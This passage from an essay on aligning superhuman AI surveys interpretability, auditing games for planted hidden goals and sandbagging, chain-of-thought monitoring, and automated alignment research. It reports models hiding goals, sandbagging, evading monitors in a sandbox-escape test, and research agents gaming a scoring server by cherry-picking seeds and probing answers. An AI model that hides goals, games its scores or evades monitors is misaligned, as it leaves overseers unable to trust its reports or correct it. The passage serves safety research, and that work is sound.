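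Scheming is a more serious problem for all three methods, and none of these experiments tested for it. A scheming model could behave well on every task that people can check and pursue its own objective elsewhere. It would get the same training signal as an honest model, and the same scores on every test with an answer key. A developer could secretly have experts check a few tasks that seem uncheckable, so that the model couldn't be sure when it was safe to misbehave. But this deters only a model that can't tell which tasks will be checked, and it doesn't help with work that no expert can check. It is better to apply these methods before a model starts scheming, but the developer then needs evidence that it hasn't started, and good behaviour on checkable tasks can't provide that.

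### Validating a training proxy

Even if a model isn't scheming, its developer has to show that success on the training tasks predicts success on the tasks that matter. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a true task and a training proxy. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy, which people can grade, might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could become excellent at predicting those results, but if the tests measure honesty badly, it may have learned little about honesty. Checking this would require grading the model's experimental designs, and the developer used a proxy because nobody could grade them reliably.

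Some people expect training on a broad range of checkable tasks to carry over to fuzzy ones. They point out that models already write well, even though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers were able to train for it directly. Models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that training will carry over to tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

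They see two ways out. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict it without grading the true task. That understanding is still immature. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations researchers have given for the weak-to-strong effect: the student's greater capacity, limits on how closely it fits the labels, and early stopping. The paper studies the effect in very simple models, including a case where student and teacher have the same capacity. Developers can hardly predict what a superhuman model will do while researchers have not settled why the effect occurs in much smaller ones.

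*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, for a certain kind of prediction task and under certain assumptions, a strong model beats its weak teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. Measuring this disagreement doesn't require correct answers. But the strong model can also disagree because it is wrong, so the assumptions have to exclude that case, and confirming them on the true task would require correct answers.

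The other option is to get better at grading the true task, for instance through debate. The proxy could still be useful, because careful grading may take too much work to apply to the huge number of examples that training needs. The developer could train on the proxy and carefully grade only a sample of the results. If it graded 300 randomly chosen outputs from the true task and found no failures, it could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, provided the grading was right. The developer would have this assurance only for tasks that its graders can still judge.

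## Checking a model's internals and its written reasoning

If the model that wrote the billing program knows about the security flaw, some trace of that knowledge should exist in the numbers it computes while it works. The developer can record all of these numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what they mean. It is attractive as a named method because nobody would have to judge the program itself. A reviewer who can't find the leak in 40,000 lines might still discover that the model was hiding one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that researchers could succeed at this before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

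A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through dozens of layers that each change it. The numbers inside a layer are called its activations. Many of them come from neurons, which are units that each produce one number. Training sets how the neurons behave, so nobody chose what each one represents.

### Probes, feature dictionaries and circuits

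A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. To build one that detects lies, a developer would:

1. Collect true statements from the model, along with lies that researchers told it to produce.
2. Record the activations in one layer as the model writes each statement.
3. Find weights that make a weighted sum of those activations high for the lies and low for the true statements.
4. Calculate the same sum when the model answers a new question.

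With activations a and weights w, the sum is:

lie score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

If the model answers that the billing program is secure and the probe's score is high, the developer has a reason to doubt the answer without having read the code. But people had to know which of the training statements were lies, so the probe has to generalise from lies they can recognise to lies they can't, much as a model does in easy-to-hard training. Extracting a model's knowledge in such cases is a separate research problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

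A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A feature dictionary is meant to list everything the model is representing, including things nobody expected. Researchers built the first ones because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so several unrelated concepts share each neuron.

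A sparse autoencoder tries to unfold them. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active entries

The first term keeps the rewritten version accurate. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A person or another AI then labels each entry by looking at the passages that activate it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as the kind of concept this method finds. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted such entries from a tiny one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and Anthropic later built a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

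In the billing program case, an active entry labelled "deceiving a reviewer" would be alarming, but it wouldn't prove that the model was deceiving anyone. The model might be working out how a fraudster would attack the program. Anthropic's researchers drew a similar distinction in the Transformer Circuits Thread, between representing lies and lying in the real world, when discussing the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. They called their work very preliminary.

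Circuit analysis traces how the model got from its input to one output. A researcher might start from the answer "this program is secure" and work backwards, finding the neurons or dictionary entries that contributed most to it, and then the earlier ones that drove those. The researcher then switches some of them off and checks whether the answer changes as expected. The analysis might show that the answer came from parts of the model that track permission checks, or from parts that track what the reviewer hopes to hear. No other tool offers such direct evidence about motives. But it explains only one answer at a time, and the model may produce the next one differently.

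All three methods can produce convincing but meaningless results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. A developer can easily check for this problem by running its lie detector on an untrained copy of the model and seeing whether it finds lies there too.

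### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers test these tools with auditing games. One team trains a secret behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know the secret try to find it. Because the behaviour was planted, the investigators' findings can be checked against a known answer, which a real audit lacks. In Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting its reward and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

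That was an encouraging result, but it concerned a single model, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore created 56 models and had an AI investigate them:

1. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. One copy subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, for instance, and another faked solutions to impossible coding problems.
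2. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it.
3. They trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The stronger one explicitly penalised confessions.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each copy with the help of one extra tool and then made ten guesses. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

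The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. Its overall success rates included these:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes many prompts and forces the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
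| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to produce far more varied text than an ordinary conversation would, without examining the model's internals. The "honesty" adjustment did harm because models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

Tools that use a model's internals helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. On the hardest models, which combined the stronger training with demonstrations of the behaviour, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

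Part of the problem seems to have been the investigator. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in one of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. A feature dictionary raised that to eight by showing entries about AI governance, although two of the prompting tools each raised it to 15. For the model that faked coding solutions, the dictionary showed an entry about the format of programming-contest problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator would presumably make better use of such evidence.

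*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a less encouraging outcome, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A sandbagging model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three of the other models as sandbaggers. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the investigators still did worse than chance, classifying two of the five correctly.

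These investigators faced opponents who were trying to beat them, and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate. The game does show how much false alarms matter, which Anthropic's 2025 study could not show because it included no innocent model that investigators could wrongly flag.

### Why a real goal may be harder to find

A goal that arises by accident in training may look quite different inside the model from one planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with short, narrow training runs, which change a small part of the model in ways that are fairly easy to read. A goal that emerged gradually over months of training on millions of tasks could be spread much more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, also treats it as unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural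 ones.

Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to work out a strategy. A real schemer might have to think about when to hide its abilities, and that thinking could leave more evidence. But it could also notice the investigators' methods and adapt to them. Nobody has a confirmed natural schemer to test, so for now this is guesswork.

The investigator in AuditBench also knew that each model had something to hide. In a real audit, finding nothing could mean that the model has no hidden goal or that the audit missed it. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and an audit detects 58% of them with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Neither figure would justify trusting a superhuman system, and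 the success rate for hidden goals that arise naturally is unknown.

Dictionary entries also become harder to label as models become more capable. People label an entry by looking at what activates it, which works for a concept they know, such as "Paris". But a model that is better than any expert at computer security may rely on concepts people have no word for, and those may be the ones that matter for the flaw in its program. The limit of human evaluation would then apply to the labelling too.

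### Reverse-engineering and the return to neurons

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from that goal to what it called "pragmatic" interpretability, which meant starting from a concrete safety problem and using whatever method helped, however simple. The AuditBench results fit that decision quite well, since varied prompting beat every tool for examining the models' internals.

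The larger ambition revived in the autumn of 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the original evidence that neurons were muddled. The paper examines Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The paper estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, OpenAI's most generous measure had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

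Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons extending a function they already have. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. To someone who doesn't know this history, the neuron's functions seem unrelated. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on whether weak activations count.

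Researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic have since reported supporting evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one large class of neurons in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could also tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

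*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

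If these findings hold up, auditors could often study the model directly instead of relying on a second network's approximation of it. Circuit analysis would benefit too. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

Understanding single neurons is not enough to understand a model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. An auditor with an accurate label for every one of these neurons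 would still have to work out what they do together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading developers knows whether interpretability techniques apply to those developers' unpublished designs.

The most useful result for safety may come from Anthropic's follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tested "unlearning" methods. These methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and a developer would normally check them by asking the model questions. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a developer that tested only the model's answers could easily have missed. The study also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, though again in models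 that researchers had altered on purpose. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI can read it and look for signs of trouble, such as a note that the reviewer probably won't open the billing program's settings file. This takes no special tools and works on today's models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it is imperfect and might not last.

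A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its internals because the text is another output, while the activations determine what the model does. The text records only part of what happened and can omit why the model reached a conclusion. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. These limits matter most when a model's actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

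In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that the models of the time could do little to control what their reasoning contained, even when researchers asked them to, which helps protect oversight. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how that sort of protection might erode. AISI then tracked this in tests of new models before their release. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

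AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what they write. When testers told them to escape from a weak simulated sandbox, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. Models still found it hard to keep things out of very long reasoning, and AISI had no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

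OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two warning signs that a model's reasoning may become harder to monitor: how much the model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that became better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. These causes will be hard to avoid because developers do all of these things to make models more capable. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. Yet it treats monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

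A plan that relies on written reasoning therefore needs a condition for when to stop relying on it. For each new model, the developer could measure the hardest problem the model can solve without writing anything down. Harmful plans simpler than that might never appear in the reasoning, while more complicated ones probably still would. The developer would stop counting a clean chain of thought as evidence once the simpler plans included any it couldn't tolerate. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls for all leading developers to publish how this ability changes as their models get better at predicting text, which would let outsiders see when a model is getting close to that point.

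### Detection and prevention

Even a perfect detector of dishonesty wouldn't make a model honest. Seven experts graded AI companies in July for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that panellists questioned the reliance on interpretability and written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". It advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection.

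The objection is correct, but a detector can still prevent harm if the developer has committed to stopping when it finds a problem. It can't supply an aligned model to use instead. A developer might find a hidden goal in one model after another and never learn how to train a model without one.

Some researchers reply that detection can guide training. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire researchers describe an early method that uses probes during reinforcement learning to reduce a model's false claims. But if training rewards a low score on the lie detector, the model can earn it by lying less or by representing its lies in a way the probe no longer detects. Training strengthens whichever change comes more easily. The score would fall in both cases, but in the second the training would have taught the model to evade the developer's safety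 check.

Written reasoning has the same weakness. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list training against a monitor as one of the things that make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. They propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's eventual answer. This requires no monitor during training, so the model has none to evade. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. This result is promising, but reasoning that predicts an answer well can still leave out the motive behind it.

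Repeated use can also make a detector less reliable, even if it plays no part in training. Suppose a detector misses 10% of models with a hidden goal, and the developer retrains each time it flags one. If retraining never removes the goal and each version's chance of going undetected is independent, there is an 88% chance that one of the first 20 versions will pass. A developer should therefore keep at least one detector in reserve, never train against it, and publish how many versions it has rejected.

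In AISI's sandbagging game, preventing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but the investigators still couldn't reliably tell which models had been sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. Developers can already use this training to get accurate results from capability tests. However, someone has to supply the correct answer, which people can't reliably do for tasks beyond human evaluation.

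None of these methods can certify that a model is aligned. That would require showing that the model has no hidden goal, and researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does. A plan could credibly name the methods as detectors of particular failures if it included success rates measured by outsiders, who would plant goals in models and test whether the methods found them. If a detector finds signs of a hidden goal and investigators confirm it in the model's behaviour, the developer has good reason to stop, but a clean result is a much weaker reason to train a more capable successor.

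## Whether "AI will do the alignment research" counts as a method

All the methods described so far have gaps that must be closed before a developer could rely on them for superhuman AI. A popular suggestion is that AI systems will close those gaps. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a growing share of the work of aligning their successors. This was the aim of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Bowkis and colleagues call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence.

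"AI will do the alignment research" is not by itself a method, because the AI would still have to find one. But the proposal can be much more specific, and experiments from 2026 give some idea of which parts of the work AI agents can already do.

### The procedure

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how it might go:

1. The developer builds a first research agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and checks that it isn't scheming.
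2. People and many copies of this agent work on aligning a somewhat more capable successor.
3. They combine all their evidence into an estimate of the chance that the successor is scheming.
4. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the research team and helps to align the next agent.
5. The agents take on more of the research in each round. Once they outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over the main responsibility for it.

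The developer hopes that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the team can always align it.

Jan Leike proposed an early version of this idea in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He described the alignment equivalent of a start-up's "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. It was an AI just aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It also wouldn't have to share everything it knew, because people would judge its ideas and keep the good ones. Leike found it much easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to think of one.

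The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) sets a higher standard, requiring the research AI to safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the research AI and then have its help. That is a good reason to prefer this approach to working unaided, but it doesn't show that either approach would work.

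Carlsmith separates this milestone from "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers hand-off under the term "deference", which means trusting AI systems with safety work and decisions that people cannot or do not check. Under full deference, the AIs would do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, deal with outside threats such as reckless rival projects, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum capability needed, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much rather gain more time.

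His essay mostly assumes that the developer has already used other means to rule out scheming. That is a big assumption, since a clean result from today's detectors is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

### How errors compound

Every handover can go wrong. If each one preserves alignment with probability 0.98, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is

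0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If each handover had a 0.9 chance of success, the overall chance would be only 12%. To have a 98% chance overall, the developer would need about 0.999 per handover. Nobody has measured the real figure, and a safety assessment that claimed 99.9% confidence would need far better evidence than anyone has now. The developer could make fewer handovers, but then each successor would be further ahead of the agents that align it.

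The calculation assumes that no agent repairs a fault it inherits, which may be too pessimistic. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an agent is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. The first agent could then have some faults, just as a good but imperfect research director can still hire people who improve the laboratory.

Suppose a sound agent has a 2% chance of producing a flawed successor, and a flawed agent has a 50% chance of producing a sound one. After twenty handovers, the latest agent has about a 96% chance of being sound, and further handovers don't change that figure. If flawed agents produce sound successors only 10% of the time, the chance is about 85% after twenty handovers. If they never do, it is 67% and keeps falling.

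Much therefore depends on the kind of fault. An agent that wants to do good research but is overconfident might notice this and correct it in the next model, whereas a scheming agent would have a strong reason to pass on its objective. Repair can also come too late. Even in the 96% case, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of the twenty successors was flawed, and that agent might do permanent damage before anyone replaced it.

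Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not about how hard it is to enter. He tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at over 90%, given a good first agent and about a month's lead over outside threats. He suggests aiming for agents that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, but admits that nobody really knows what level is enough.

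### Nine agents on a problem with a score

The best-known test of automated alignment research is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it in full. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. The agents could submit a trained model's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR, the share of the performance gap that the training had recovered.

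The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because they did better when they could run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

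The methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic reports that the best one scored 0.94 on checking maths solutions and 0.47 on checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. Another top method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The researchers apparently never tried the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set the trial up badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data used to develop them.

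The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Besides telling the strong model to pick the most common maths answer and running code to read off the results, they did two things that took advantage of the scoring server:

- They trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model.
- They changed their prediction on a single test question and checked whether the PGR went up or down. This revealed the correct answer, and they used the trick on the questions they were least sure about.

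The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully. Because the agents could consult the server as often as they liked, the 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. The maths and code results are better evidence.

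This was a success on a real research problem, but the problem had known correct answers, which a developer would lack for the most important questions about superhuman AI. Anthropic hopes that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked generally, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzier research tasks. That would be a big step, but none of the methods has yet been shown to work that generally.

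### Fixing known alignment failures

In August 2026, another Anthropic team moved closer to everyday safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that public tests can already measure, such as deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem:

1. Four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed earlier research.
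2. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't invent the reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring model read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.

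The agents made progress on all ten problems. Chen and colleagues found that the winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score, with deception at 82% and power seeking at 41%. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been told about, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The methods that produced these gains also reduced all ten models' ability to follow precise instructions, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods passed the check for lost capabilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

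Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

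They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, the agent imitated the format of a test in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the winning methods came from a confirmed cheat. However, the model that reviewed suspicious attempts was the same Claude Opus 4.8 that powered the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

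Another trial resembled an actual handover. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Training on about 2,400 of Sonnet 5's examples brought the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

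It is encouraging that a weaker model could do this for a stronger one with so few resources. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, which had served as an independent check in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. They also warn that agents can't work this way on a failure that nobody has built a test for, and some failures may be too rare or mild in today's models for anyone to have built one.

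### Research without a score

Much of alignment research is deciding what to test and what the results mean. Researchers call this skill "research taste", and the evidence on whether AI has it varies with how much of the problem people define in advance.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it using eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a numerical score. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task set the standard. A model that reached that score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient.

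Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a given result. The tasks gave fast feedback and were deliberately easy to verify, and the models never had to choose the problem.

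When agents improve a score, they may do it without new ideas. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents raised results on 20 scientific benchmarks, mostly through longer training, larger models and better settings. The paper calls this "auto-engineering, not auto-research".

The results differ when people don't supply a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

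The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They began with ideas much like those of the original authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget.

The agents' response to criticism is especially relevant to alignment. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. So AI reviewers could recognise bad research even though the agents couldn't fix it.

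This was a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and TasteVal suggests that they are improving fast at parts of research. For now, agents seem to be strong researchers when someone else has defined success, but weak when they have to define it themselves.

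### Errors that honest agents make

The rejected papers were a fairly safe kind of failure, because the graders could see that they were bad. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks good but is wrong, which could leave a developer with a convincing safety assessment that contains an error nobody has noticed. They set aside sabotage by the agents. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developer would at least know about that failure.

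They expect more such errors in AI research than in human research. Besides the effect of training for approval and the risk of "alien mistakes", they give reasons that apply specifically to handing over research:

- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, so reviewers will be under pressure to skim.
- A solution for superintelligence may rest on concepts that people can't follow.
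- Agents will eventually invent their own measures of alignment. If one of these has a hidden flaw, all the later work that tries to improve that measure will inherit it.
- Copies of one model share training and blind spots, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches a new model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation, and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. At first, people make the main judgements about what the results mean. As automation advances, Bowkis and colleagues expect people's role to become more like that of a funding body judging the output of a grant.

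Errors of judgement in research on making AI more capable tend to show up as disappointing scores, but an error in alignment research may go unnoticed until a developer has released a dangerous system.

John Wentworth makes a blunter version of the argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thinks the most likely route to catastrophe is "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. In his scenario, a developer asks its first useful research AI to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and the AI produces a plausible answer. The developer can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so it accepts the answer and goes ahead. If the researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, it may produce arguments that satisfy them, which is easier than solving the problem. Even if they use interpretability tools and correctly conclude that the AI isn't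 scheming, its answer may still be wrong.

One possible reply, from Leike's original argument, is that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they also couldn't recognise one written by a human colleague, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Carlsmith explains that the comparison is imperfect because people judge a colleague's work partly by how the colleague produced it, and they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of that for an AI that learned from approval, so they would have to rely more on the work itself, and experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

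Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because he thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. People have a good record of judging experiments and can check formal proofs. He would automate this kind of work first and use it to improve methods such as scalable oversight and the detection of scheming. Those methods would then help people judge conceptual research, such as arguments about how a superintelligence would behave. Today, people can test such research mainly by thinking hard about it.

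This order makes sense, and the two Anthropic studies support its early part. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies to the later part. An experiment can have a clear result while its implications for a much more capable model remain a matter of judgement, so automated experiments will help only if someone can judge those implications well. Wentworth's prediction that developers will accept slop is less certain, because it depends on how careful they are, and a developer could refuse to proceed on an answer it can't verify.

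### Is AI doing the homework?

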